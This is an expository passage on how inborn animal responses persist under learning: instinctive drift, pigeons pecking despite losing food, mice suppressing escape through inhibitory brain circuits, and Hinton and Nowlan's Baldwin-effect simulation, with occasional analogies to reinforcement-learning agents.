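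The Brelands called this pattern *instinctive drift*. After enough repetitions, the trained response gives way to one that the species uses to get food in the wild. Pigs root for food, and rubbing may help a raccoon strip the shell from a crayfish. The inborn responses took more effort than the trained ones and delayed the meal, so laziness does not explain the drift.

The report's evidence is limited. The Brelands chose their examples "more or less at random" from a larger number of failures. They did not count the pigs or run comparison groups, and there was only one raccoon. But the pigs had carried coins properly for weeks, so they had plenty of experience with the rewarded action. Rooting therefore counts as a retained default, although it took over only after a period of good performance.

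In another exhibit, a caged chicken pulled a loop to swing a small bat, and earned food at the other end of the cage if the ball reached the back fence of a toy baseball field. This worked until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. Well-trained chickens then chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it, although they had never had access to it before and never got food for chasing it. The Brelands put the cage back, since it was the cage and not the training that had kept the birds from chasing the ball.

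### Pigeons that peck and lose their food

Psychologists later produced the same conflict under controlled conditions. They began with Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal comes before food regardless of what the animal does. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins repeatedly lit a small disc, called a key, on the wall of a pigeon's box and then delivered grain. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) reports that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, and most started between the 20th and 40th trials. Pigeons did not reliably peck when the food came before the light or at unrelated times.

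In *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, Williams and Williams (1969) lit a key for six seconds and then gave the pigeon grain. A single peck at the key turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten birds trained under this rule from the start began pecking, and nine persisted. Other birds, whose pecking had previously been followed by grain, slowed down slightly under the new rule but went on pecking for more than 1,000 trials.

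Too little exploration cannot explain this result. A pigeon that pecks on some trials but not others gets food only when it holds back, so it repeatedly experiences both outcomes. A Q-learner with the same experience would learn that holding back is better and would stop pecking except when exploring.

Another objection is that pecking may have been rewarded in a different way. Food normally arrived just as the key light went out, so a pigeon could have learned to value the light going out, which a peck caused immediately. This may have contributed in some birds. In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz removed the effect by leaving the light on after a peck while still cancelling the food. The pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials.

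In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon red-key trials, in which pecking cancelled the food, and white-key trials, in which pecking made no difference. They matched how often food came in the two kinds of trial. They found that cancelling the food when a pigeon pecked affected the birds' behaviour but did not eliminate the pecking.

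A second experiment by the same pair, reported in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972), suggests why. They measured how long each peck lasted. A pigeon's first pecks were short under every procedure, and rewarding short pecks did not change how often they occurred. Long pecks did respond to reward. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding movements and are strengthened directly by food, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. If they are right, two mechanisms control pecking, and rewarding a pigeon for holding back can affect only the one that produces long pecks.

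Learning had more influence over where the pigeons pecked. In another of Williams and Williams's experiments, a second key lit up at the same time as the first, but pecking the second key had no effect. The pigeons pecked mostly at this harmless key and so kept their food. When the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without any signal, the birds soon switched keys. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) describes these results and a test of a third key that stayed lit all the time. Pigeons pecked at that key when it was the only one available, but it did not draw them away from a key that lit up shortly before food.

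### Chicks that chase their food away

Hungry animals also tend to walk towards food. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested whether chicks could learn to do the opposite. Forty newly hatched cockerels learned to eat from a cup in a long, narrow alley. A motor then moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 of the birds, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach the food only by walking away from it. If one of these chicks was 10 cm from the cup and walked 4 cm towards it, the cup moved 8 cm and the gap widened to 14 cm. If the chick walked 4 cm away, the cup followed and the gap shrank to 6 cm.

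For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they had to walk towards it, but further than usual. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half the walls enclosing the chick moved with it. Each chick had 100 trials over ten days, and a trial counted as a success if the chick reached the food within a minute.

| What moved | Success when the food moved twice as far as the chick | Success when it moved half as far |
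|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| Everything the chick could see | 22% | 94% |

When Hershberger turned the motor off, all four groups succeeded on at least 96% of trials. The chicks that had failed evidently could walk and wanted the food. Some had run so fast after the retreating cup that they slipped and fell.

At first, the chicks for which only the cup moved learned to go to a piece of glitter tape marking the point in the alley where bird and cup would meet, then turn and eat. With practice, they began to turn towards the cup too early, which sent it away, and they ended up chasing it back and forth. Every chick in this group improved and then got worse, much as the Brelands' pigs had.

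Chick No. 3 did best in the hardest condition, succeeding in 54 of its last 60 trials. It stretched its neck, looked above the cup and sidestepped along the alley until the glitter tape was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head in the wrong place and saw the cup, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did. This is a clear case of a bypassed response, because the chick had learned to avoid the sight that triggered its approach, while the approach had not changed.

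Hershberger proposed that a chick chooses what it wants to see getting closer, and an automatic feedback loop moves its legs to reduce the remaining distance. When the apparatus reverses the effect of walking, the same loop increases the distance. In his theory, some nervous systems can eventually reorganise such a loop, but he saw no sign of this in the chicks.

The experiment does not prove that reorganisation is impossible. The birds were only two weeks old at the end of testing and had spent most of their lives in small, dark cages. The procedure may also have slightly encouraged them to chase the food. When a chick chased it to the end of the alley, the light went out and the experimenter put the chick back at its starting point, which was closer to the food. Five chicks averaged only about nine successes in 100 trials, perhaps partly because they had too little experience of the right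 action. That would not explain why some birds learned the right action and then got worse.

### Eyes and brains wired the wrong way round

The most extreme cases come from surgery. In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees. The animals then lunged down when food was above them and forward when it was behind them. They never learned to correct the error, however often they missed. Hershberger considered such results weaker evidence about goal-directed action because the movements were reflexes and the experimenter had altered the animal's body.

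An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on animal learning describes a similar result in hamsters. A hamster normally turns its head towards something that appears at the edge of its vision. The lecturer had lesioned the brains of very young hamsters, which caused part of the optic tract to grow to the wrong side of the brain. When something appeared in the affected part of the visual field, the animals turned the wrong way. They never got a reward for doing so, but they never learned to turn the right way.

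Hamsters with normal brains did better on a related task. The lecturer showed them something on one side, then immediately touched their whiskers on the other side, where the reward was. They learned to turn towards the reward, but usually began with a slight movement towards what they had seen and then stopped it. Any small change in the surroundings brought the original turn straight back, so learning had suppressed it without erasing it. These hamsters may also have had an advantage because the touch itself triggered a turn towards the reward, which training could build on.

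Sperry's animals and the rewired hamsters are the clearest evidence that a nervous system can contain connections that reward does not change. They are weaker evidence about competition between instinct and learning, because they gave no sign of having learned the correct movement, whereas the pigs had learned what to do and then drifted away from it.

### A preference learned early in life

Learning can also produce a preference that later learning does not override. Some birds learn when young which kind of animal to court, a process called sexual imprinting, and may court another species if they grew up with it. According to the MIT lecture, which follows the work of the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, such a bird eventually mates with its own species and raises young if it spends a long time without access to the species it imprinted on. If the other species then returns, the bird goes back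 to courting it, either immediately or gradually, so the reward from successful mating has not replaced the earlier preference.

The lecture gives no numbers, so it is hard to say how reliable the effect is. The effect also varies between and within species. Male mallards can imprint on another species, but females cannot, because an inborn response to the drake's mating colours dominates their choice of mate.

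A bird acquires an imprinted preference from experience, and only the timing is inborn. Experience has a large effect early in life and much less later, as in a Q-learner whose step sizes shrink too fast.

### Two kinds of learning in competition

The usual explanation for the pigeons and pigs is that two kinds of learning compete to control the same movements. In Pavlovian learning, the animal learns what predicts food, but its response to that prediction, such as approaching and pecking, is innate and occurs whether or not it helps. In instrumental learning, the animal learns which actions lead to food and can in principle adopt any action that works. On this account, the pig has learned that the coin predicts food, so it directs its evolved rooting behaviour at the coin.

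Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) had offered a related account of both instinctive drift and the pecking pigeons. They argued that one set of principles determines what an animal does in a situation before any reward, and that reward then eliminates some of this behaviour. They compared this to natural selection, which also works on existing variation.

Welch might have replied that the animals were maximising reward, because rooting is itself pleasant for a pig. Some animals do have fixed rewards of this kind. According to the MIT lecture, ravens and jackdaws choose nest material by how well it holds when they push it into the nest. Soft wire holds so well that they can become almost addicted to it, although it makes a poor nest. The Brelands' report does not rule out a similar explanation for the pigs. It fits the pigeons less well, because they do not reliably peck a lit key unless food follows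 the light. Any pleasure in pecking would have to depend on expecting food, which would make the two explanations hard to tell apart.

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, turned the standard account into a small model of the pigeon experiment. The simulated pigeon learns three numbers by the same kind of gradual correction as a Q-learner:

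- v, the average reward it gets when the key lights up
- q_N, the reward it gets when it withholds the peck
- q_G, the reward it gets when it pecks

Food counts as 1 and no food as 0. With enough experience, q_N approaches 1 and q_G approaches 0, so the instrumental side of the model learns the rule perfectly. The other side adds a push towards pecking that grows with v. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of this automatic push:

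score of withholding = (1 − ω) · (q_N − v)

score of pecking = (1 − ω) · (q_G − v) + ω · v

The probability of withholding depends on the difference between the scores:

P(withhold) = 1 / (1 + exp[ −μ · (score of withholding − score of pecking) ])

Here μ sets how strongly the pigeon favours the action with the higher score. Suppose μ is 5, ω is 0.8 and the pigeon has recently got food on 90% of trials, so v is 0.9. Withholding then scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and pecking scores 0.2 × (−0.9) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.54. So the pigeon withholds on only 7% of trials and loses most of its food.

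As a result, the light becomes a poorer predictor of food. When v has fallen to 0.1, withholding scores 0.18 and pecking 0.06, so the pigeon withholds on 65% of trials and v rises again. The two effects balance when it withholds on about 38% of trials. More training does not change this, because q_N and q_G are already correct. The table gives the balance point for other weights, again with μ = 5.

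| Weight ω of the automatic response | Share of trials on which the pigeon withholds and gets food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 24% |

In the formula, doubling the value of the food has the same effect as doubling μ. If ω is below 2/3, the pigeon withholds more often. If ω is above 2/3, it withholds less often, because the larger reward strengthens the automatic push more than the learned response. At ω = 0.8, doubling the food's value lowers the share from 38% to 34%, and the share never drops below 25%, however valuable the food becomes. This could explain why greater hunger made the Brelands' pigs worse, if hunger makes food more valuable to a pig. A large enough reward can normally outweigh a KL penalty, but it can't outweigh an automatic push this strong.

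The model explains the timing less well. The automatic push starts at zero and grows as the light comes to predict food, but this takes far fewer trials than the pigs completed in their weeks of good performance. Dayan and colleagues suggest that animals first act by considering consequences and later act from habit, and that automatic responses interfere more with habits. They propose testing this by damaging the brain areas that support each kind of control.

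They also simulated an agent that was heading for food in a maze when a light it associated with food came on elsewhere. With a small ω, the light hardly affected the agent's path, but with a large ω, the agent went to the light first from almost anywhere in the maze. The paper compares this with an observation by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who put food on the far side of a bent fence. Dogs that started far enough from the food ran round the fence and ate the food, while those that started close to the fence ran straight towards the food and didn't get it.

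### When people have to hold back

The same conflict appears in people, in a milder form. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, used a task in which volunteers learned by trial and error whether to press a button. The task had four conditions:

- press to win a reward
- press to avoid a loss
- do not press, to win a reward
- do not press, to avoid a loss

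A purely instrumental learner would find all four conditions equally easy. If the prospect of reward automatically encourages action and the prospect of loss discourages it, holding back to win a reward and pressing to avoid a loss should be harder. People did learn to press for a reward more successfully than to hold back for one, and the pattern reversed for losses. Lesaint and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that many people struggle to learn to win by not acting. Guitart-Masip and colleagues concluded that success depended on overcoming Pavlovian biases that are partly inborn and partly changeable. In brain scans, success also depended on activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in stopping a movement.

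Danger has a comparable effect on rats. Balkenius explains in *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that a rat learns almost immediately to run away from an electric shock, but finds it very hard or impossible to learn to press a bar to avoid one. A frightened rat tends to freeze, which keeps it from pressing the bar. When pressing the bar instead removed the rat from the box, rats easily learned to press it. The movement was the same, but it now led to escape, which a frightened rat is already inclined to seek.

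In the model of Dayan and colleagues, all this depends on the weight ω. They thought it would normally be high, because evolution has had a long time to test responses such as approaching food, but that it might fall if those responses did badly in a particular environment. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, proposed a more specific rule, that the brain gives more weight to whichever kind of learning predicts reward better. If the learner's actions make no difference to the outcome, keeping a separate estimate for each action wastes data. After 20 trials, ten with a press and ten without, each of those estimates would rest on ten observations, while a single estimate for the signal would rest on all 20. The automatic response should therefore count for more when outcomes are uncontrollable. In their experiments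 with people, the bias towards acting for reward was indeed stronger when participants had less control.

This rule makes the pigeons' pecking harder to explain. A pigeon in Williams and Williams's experiment had complete control over whether the food came, so ω should have fallen and the pecking should have stopped. Perhaps ω changes slowly, or only within limits the species inherits. We can't settle this from the pigeon experiment, because the original 1969 result may not apply to all pigeons.

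### Animals that learned to stop

Many animals in these experiments overcame the inborn response. Most of the Brelands' chickens knocked the capsules off the slide without trouble, and one of Williams and Williams's pigeons collected more than 90% of the available food. Lesaint and colleagues also describe a later study in which pecking fell sharply. Sanabria and colleagues, who ran that study, argued that the few remaining pecks were no more than one would expect after a light had stopped predicting food altogether.

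Lesaint and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between individual birds. In their simulation, one system plans ahead and learns that pecking cancels the food. The other attaches value to objects, such as the key, and encourages the bird to engage with the valuable ones. When the second system has a weight of 0.9, the simulated pigeons lose almost half of their food throughout the simulation. When its weight is 0.2, they soon stop pecking except on occasional trials. The simulation also reproduces the switch to the harmless key, which keeps its full value because food always follows it. Each peck at the other key cancels the food and so lowers that key's value.

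This explanation is plausible, but the simulation is not a strong test of it, because Lesaint and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand until the simulated pigeons resembled the real ones. A peck also turned off the light in the first experiment but not in the second, which may explain part of the difference in results. Still, the range of results rules out a simple answer from either side of the dispute, since the same inborn response can persist in one pigeon for more than 1,000 trials in which pecking loses it the reward, and almost disappear in another.

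Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* are a more famous example of unchangeable instinct than any of these, but a weaker one. A female drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, then comes out to pull it in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, she repeats this endlessly.

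In *The Sphex story* (2013), Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the observation in 1879. Fabre reported a wasp that repeated the routine about 40 times. But when he repeated the test on wasps from another colony, they pulled the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Keijzer found that later experiments also gave mixed results, and that endless repetition is not the normal outcome.

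## Mice that learn not to flee a looming shadow

Laboratory mice run for shelter when a dark disc expands on a screen above them, mimicking a diving hawk. Most flee the first time they see the disc, but about 15 minutes of training can stop them. Neuroscientists have traced part of the brain circuit behind this change, so they can switch off pieces of it in a trained mouse and test whether the instinct remains.

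### From fleeing to ignoring

In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (2022), Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues put each mouse in a box half a metre long, with a shelter at one end and a computer screen overhead. When the mouse reached the far end, a black disc expanded on the screen five times in a row, taking a fifth of a second each time. The researchers counted an escape if the mouse got back to the shelter within five seconds and ran fast enough. The 44 untrained mice escaped on all but 7 of 132 trials, and on three of those seven they froze.

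During training, an opaque barrier kept the mouse at the far end, where it could neither see nor reach the shelter. It saw 24 discs, one every 40 seconds. All were equally dark, but their contrast with the background rose through eight levels, so the first ones were faint. The researchers then removed the barrier, let the mouse explore for seven minutes and tested it with the full-strength disc. The 59 trained mice failed to escape on 171 of 177 trials, and they never froze. Four mice first tested two weeks after training also ignored the disc on all 12 trials. The gradual rise in contrast was unnecessary, since eight mice that saw 24 full-strength discs from behind the barrier later escaped on only 1 of 24 trials.

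The mice's learning was specific to the disc; they had not simply become calmer or decided that the box was safe. Trained mice fled a loud noise at the far end of the box on 11 of 12 trials, about as often as untrained mice. They also retreated from a live cricket tethered there as often as untrained mice did.

This conflict is milder than the one between a pigeon's pecking and its food, because a mouse that ignored the disc saved only a little time and effort. The mouse's default may also be easier to override through learning. When a pigeon holds back, it gets grain, which renews the link between the light and food, but nothing followed the disc that could renew the mouse's fear. Mice can also improve when more is at stake. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) confronted mice with a moving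 object as the mice pursued rewards. The mice failed to get the rewards at first but gradually improved.

### How fleeing protects the fear

Training worked poorly on mice that had just fled the disc. Lenzi and colleagues showed six mice three discs in the open box less than 12 minutes before training, and the mice fled every time. After training, they still escaped on 13 of 18 trials, compared with 1 of 30 for mice trained without this earlier test. Another six mice fled the disc about a day before training and escaped on 4 of 18 trials after it. The difference between that rate and 1 of 30 could be due to chance.

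The six mice seem to have learned least because they had been able to run. Lenzi and colleagues suggest that fleeing may make the escape pathways more excitable for a while and so prevent the learning. The number of discs cannot explain the result, because these mice had seen the most. Early exposure to full-strength discs does not explain it either, because mice that saw only such discs from behind the barrier learned well. The effect was large, though the groups were small.

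Fleeing can also preserve the instinct by keeping the mouse from finding out that the disc is harmless. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, report that mice with access to a shelter often keep running from dark discs through many repetitions and several sessions. *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which some house mice stayed in the shelter for more than ten minutes and the researchers could not test them further. The number of mice that responded fell as the discs continued, but only because these mice had dropped out. The wall robot has the same problem if it reverses before it can touch the charger. But a lack of evidence cannot explain Lenzi's result, because the mice that had fled went on to see all 24 training discs.

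The protection is temporary, since the mice that Mederos and colleagues tested stopped fleeing after several days even with the shelter open throughout. *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses* (Albrecht, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) found that many mice adapted much faster, responding less after only one or two discs even though they had a shelter. But these mice were less fearful from the start. At two months old, the typical male reacted to 40% of the discs on the first day and the typical female to 60%, and most of the reactions were freezing.

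Sex and housing may explain some of the variation between laboratories. Lenzi's team used only males, and Albrecht and colleagues found that adult females adapted less than adult males. Lenzi's team also kept the mice alone for at least two days before testing. Untrained mice that lived in a group of 20 fled on 26 of 45 trials, while mice that had lived alone for a month fled on 59 of 60. Isolation therefore partly caused the near-perfect escape rate that training overcame.

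### A brake on the escape circuit

The escape depends on two structures in the midbrain. The superior colliculus receives signals from the eyes, and if its response to the disc is strong enough, it activates the periaqueductal grey, which starts the run. This pathway can work without the more recently evolved forebrain. A small region called the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus can suppress the pathway. The nucleus receives signals from the eyes and the visual cortex, and most of its cells inhibit the cells they connect to, including many in the superior colliculus.

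Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, showed how strongly the nucleus can suppress flight. Untrained mice fled from faint discs on 37% of trials. When a drug suppressed the inhibitory cells of the nucleus, the figure rose to 82%. In another experiment, the researchers genetically modified cells in the nucleus so that a laser could activate them. With the laser on, mice that normally fled from dark discs almost every time neither fled nor froze.

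The brake acts mainly on responses to things the mouse sees. Stimulating the nucleus's connections in the superior colliculus cut the escape rate for moderately dark discs from 71% to 30%. The escape rate for a sound fell only from 52% to 43%, which could be chance. This may partly explain why Lenzi's trained mice still fled from noise.

Mederos and colleagues then asked where learning changes this system. They used a version of Lenzi's training and silenced different parts of the brain at different stages. They first silenced a group of higher visual areas, parts of the cortex that further process signals from the primary visual cortex.

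| Region silenced | When | What the mice did when the disc appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | Before any training | Fled as usual |
| Higher visual areas | During training | Failed to learn, and still fled afterwards |
| Higher visual areas | After training | Ignored it, as they had learned to do |
| Geniculate nucleus | After training | Fled while the laser was on, and ignored it again once the laser was off |

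Mice therefore need the cortex to learn to ignore the disc but not to ignore it later, so the lasting change must be somewhere else. The researchers next silenced individual connections during training. Mice failed to learn without the connection from the higher visual areas to the geniculate nucleus. They learned normally without the connection from those areas to the superior colliculus, or the one from the primary visual cortex to the geniculate nucleus.

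The last row of the table is the most important evidence on whether learning erased the escape response. Nine trained mice started fleeing again as soon as the laser silenced the nucleus, and stopped when the laser was turned off. They had received no new training, so learning could not have erased the response.

Silencing the nucleus also makes untrained mice more likely to flee, so this experiment alone does not show that the nucleus stores what the mouse has learned. Mederos and colleagues therefore studied the cells in the nucleus that receive signals from the higher visual areas. Activating these cells stopped untrained mice from fleeing, and destroying them before training impaired learning.

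The researchers also recorded from the nucleus while mice learned. Of the cells that responded to the disc, 29% came to respond more strongly, 13% more weakly and 58% about as strongly as before. Most of the cells that the higher visual areas excite came to respond more strongly. Their response stayed larger even when the researchers cut off the signals from the cortex, as one would expect if the change is in the nucleus itself. Mice in which the response grew earlier learned faster.

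Before training, nearby cells inhibit the cells that can prevent an escape. During training, endocannabinoids (molecules the brain makes that act on the same receptors as cannabis) cause a lasting reduction in this inhibition. The escape-preventing cells then respond more strongly to the disc and inhibit the superior colliculus, so the mouse stays where it is. Drugs that blocked endocannabinoid signalling in the nucleus prevented learning. A drug that mimicked the signal made mice stop fleeing for a long time without any training.

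The results fit suppression of the instinct much better than the overwriting that the paper's title suggests. The escape circuit still works, but learning increases inhibition, which stops the circuit from responding to the disc.

Learning probably also acts outside the geniculate nucleus. *A Basal Ganglia Circuit for Learning to Suppress Escape Behaviour*, a conference abstract from the same London research centre, reports that mice with damage to the tail of the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, did not flee at all. In healthy mice, the disc triggered a dopamine signal to this region, which shrank during training except in mice that failed to learn. Stimulating the dopamine fibres during training made learning less likely. Training may therefore weaken a signal that promotes escape as well as strengthen the brake. If so, part of the change is closer to erasure, but the erasure is presumably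 limited, because silencing the nucleus was enough to bring the fleeing back.

### Fear that returns

A change of surroundings can also bring back a suppressed fear. In *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026) showed mice a small disc gliding across a screen like a bird cruising overhead, which usually makes mice freeze. Untrained mice froze on 27 of 29 trials, but mice that had watched the disc pass 130 times in nine minutes froze on only 8 of 31.

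The researchers then trained mice in one of two boxes. One had patterned walls, and the other had bare walls and bubble wrap on the floor. Mice tested in the same box froze on 8 of 27 trials, while mice tested in the other box froze on 24 of 27, about as often as untrained mice. The effect was reversible. Nine mice froze on 24 of 26 trials in the unfamiliar box, on 7 of 26 the next day in the box where they had trained, and on 23 of 27 when they returned to the other box several days later. Training had evidently left the freezing response intact, and whether the mice froze depended on which box they were in.

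Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, got a different result with the expanding disc. They showed it to mice repeatedly on six consecutive days, without a shelter, until it no longer made them freeze or hide. The mice still did not respond to it in a new arena in a different room, or three weeks later. Learned fears, such as fear of a tone that came before a shock, tend to return in a new place or after a delay, even after this kind of training. Six days of training may have taught the mice that the disc was harmless everywhere, rather than only in one box, as nine minutes did. Qi and colleagues note that the amount and spacing of training affect how far habituation depends on place. But the two experiments also used different discs, and nobody has yet varied only the length of training.

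Conway and colleagues brought the fear back by shocking the mice's feet at the end of one series of discs. The next day the disc made the mice freeze again, but they did not run for the shelter. A shock without the disc had no such effect. The researchers repeated the procedure on other mice with a disc that gradually darkened instead of expanding, which mice do not naturally fear, and these mice did not come to fear it. So the original fear must have left something behind that helped the mice relearn it.

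When the mice froze again after the shock, the freezing now depended on the hippocampus, a part of the forebrain that is important for memory, so the old instinct had not simply returned. The superior colliculus and periaqueductal grey responded strongly to the disc at first and much less after the six days of training, and their responses stayed low after the shock. Conway and colleagues marked cells in the lower part of the hippocampus that were active when mice first saw the disc. Silencing those cells did not affect the inborn fear. After the shock, however, silencing them stopped the mice from freezing, and the freezing came back 90 seconds later, once the cells were working again.

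The same outward behaviour thus came to depend on a different part of the brain. The return of a behaviour therefore does not always show that it had only been suppressed. When freezing returns in a different box, or fleeing returns because a laser has silenced the brake, the mouse has had no new training, so the response must have been there all along. The shock, however, was new training, and at least part of what returned after it was a learned fear.

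The evidence that the midbrain was no longer involved is mixed. Overall activity there, measured with a protein that marks recently active cells, had recovered after the shock, but activity in the cells that originally responded to the disc had not. The mice may have been using some of the old circuit in a new way.

### An inborn response that needs experience

Mice flee the first time they see a looming disc, so the escape response has so far counted as inborn. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, found that it also depends on what a mouse has seen. Mice open their eyes at about two weeks old. At three weeks they fled from the disc on 18% of trials, and at four weeks on 66%.

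The researchers kept some mice in complete darkness during that fourth week. Afterwards these mice fled on only 22% of trials, compared with 54% for mice kept in the same kind of box with normal lighting. They could still see the disc, because they froze on 30% of trials, about four times as often as the mice kept in the light. Another group spent a further week in ordinary light after the darkness and still fled on only 23% of trials. But mice that had a single test session with looming discs straight after the darkness fled on 41% of trials a week later, close to the 42% for normally reared mice of the same age.

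Narushima and colleagues conclude that the response is not entirely innate and that mice need experience or learning to develop it. They are right, but mice that grow up in normal light do not need to have seen a looming disc before. From four weeks of age, these mice fled on between 42% and 66% of trials in their first test session. Only the mice that had missed a week of vision seemed to need exposure to the discs, and their improvement was only just statistically significant.

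The young mice became more afraid for no obvious reason, since the discs did them no harm. In Lenzi's adult mice, a series of equally harmless discs almost eliminated the escape response. The same kind of experience can apparently help to build an instinct in young mice and suppress it in adults.

The response changes with age even without such interference. Albrecht and colleagues found that mice escaped most often at about one month old and mostly froze at two and four months. A mouse's default is therefore the response that its genes and upbringing have produced by the time an experimenter first shows it a disc.

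### Reflexes that fade in infancy

Human babies are born with reflexes that disappear within months, and these too are suppressed. If someone presses a finger into a young baby's palm, the baby's fingers close around it. Pressing the sole just behind the toes makes the toes curl. According to *The Grasp Reflex and Moro Reflex in Infants* (Futagi, Toribe and Suzuki, 2012), all healthy babies have the hand reflex for the first three months and the foot reflex for the first six. The hand reflex is usually gone by six months and the foot reflex by twelve.

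The circuit for grasping is in the spinal cord, and even babies born without most of their brain have the reflex. As the brain matures, areas at the front that help to plan movements increasingly inhibit the spinal circuit. If a stroke or tumour damages these areas in an adult, the reflex can return. In one group of patients, it appeared in 21 of 32 with damage to the inner side of a frontal lobe and in 8 of 30 with damage to the outer side. *Evaluating Primitive Reflexes in Early Childhood as a Potential Biomarker* (2025) explains that doctors call such reflexes "frontal release signs". According to Futagi and colleagues, the return of these reflexes suggests that they are "only inhibited, and not lost" after infancy.

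Futagi and colleagues attribute the loss of the grasp reflex in babies to the maturing brain, although it happens around the time when babies start to use their hands voluntarily. Babies do not lose the reflex by discovering that letting go earns more reward, so it is weaker evidence about learning than the mice are, but it shows how long a suppressed response can last. In one adult who had the grasp reflex after a stroke, researchers stimulated the nerves at the wrist and measured a response 40 thousandths of a second later. That is too fast for a signal to travel up to the brain's cortex and back, so the spinal circuit was still working after years of voluntary grasping.

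## Simulated agents with inborn reflexes and learned behaviour

Researchers can evolve simulated agents as often as they like and inspect every connection in the agents that result. They can't rerun the evolution of animals to find out, for example, why a pig is born ready to root but has to learn to carry coins. They have used simulated agents to study when selection makes a behaviour inborn, and what happens when a designer combines a fixed reflex with a learning system.

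### When selection makes a behaviour inborn

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms whose brains have 20 possible connections. An organism gains an advantage only if all 20 are right. Each connection has a gene, which comes in three versions: one fixes the connection correctly, one fixes it wrongly, and one leaves it as a switch that the organism can set during its life. The organism learns by setting its switches at random on every trial until it hits on the right combination.

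Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the full settings. There are 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 trials. At the start, a gene has a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being learnable. An organism that succeeds on trial i has the fitness

F = 1 + 19 · (1000 − i) / 1000

Fitness is an organism's relative chance of contributing to the next generation. It is 20 for an organism born with every connection right and 1 for an organism that never succeeds.

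A single wrong gene makes success impossible, because learning cannot change it. About three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, and these have 13 learnable connections on average. A random guess sets all 13 correctly about once in 8,192 tries, so over a lifetime of guessing, such an organism has roughly a one in nine chance of succeeding.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism born with more connections set correctly has fewer left to guess, so it tends to succeed sooner and leave more offspring. The right settings spread through the population even though no organism passes on what it learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Without learning, only an organism born with all 20 connections right would have any advantage, and that is one of 1,048,576 possible combinations. The simulation never solved the problem without learning.

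However, selection does not make everything inborn. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of an organism with no wrong genes and a given number of learnable ones.

| Learnable connections | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 12 | 3.14 |
| 15 | 1.29 |

Going from ten learnable connections to nine raises expected fitness by 48%, but going from one to none raises it by only 0.2%, because an organism with one learnable connection finds the right setting in about two trials. Hinton and Nowlan noted that there is therefore very little selection for making the last few connections inborn.

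Harvey showed that, typically within ten generations of the first success, at least half of the population's genes come from that one organism, including whichever learnable connections it happened to have. From then on, the main influence on which connections stay learnable is genetic drift, the random variation in which organisms reproduce. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 organisms have the learnable version of a gene, and the correct inborn version would raise their fitness by 0.2%. Selection would reduce the 300 by less than one organism per generation, while chance would typically move the number up or down by about 14. Eventually drift removes one of the versions altogether, sometimes the inborn one.

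In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one connection had become learnable in every organism after 500 generations. Between 6% and 20% of all genes were still learnable. The figure in Hinton and Nowlan's graph appears to be about 45%, and Harvey could not explain the difference. Either way, the model shows that a behaviour found in every adult may still depend on learning, because having to learn it is only a slight disadvantage.

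Hinton and Nowlan's model is deliberately extreme. They say that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would struggle to find a solution unaided, and that it concerns predictable features of the environment. If the right setting changed from one generation to the next, selection would favour leaving it to learning. In *Cooperation as Well as Learning*, Houghton (2025) used a similar simulation and found that cooperation can also guide evolution, so learning is not the only way to give an incomplete set of genes some value.

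Learning helps in this model only if the organism can recognise the right combination when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. They suggest that some traits that are now inborn may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach. If so, evolution would have fixed the reward for reaching a goal before it fixed the action that reaches it.

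### Inborn goals before inborn actions

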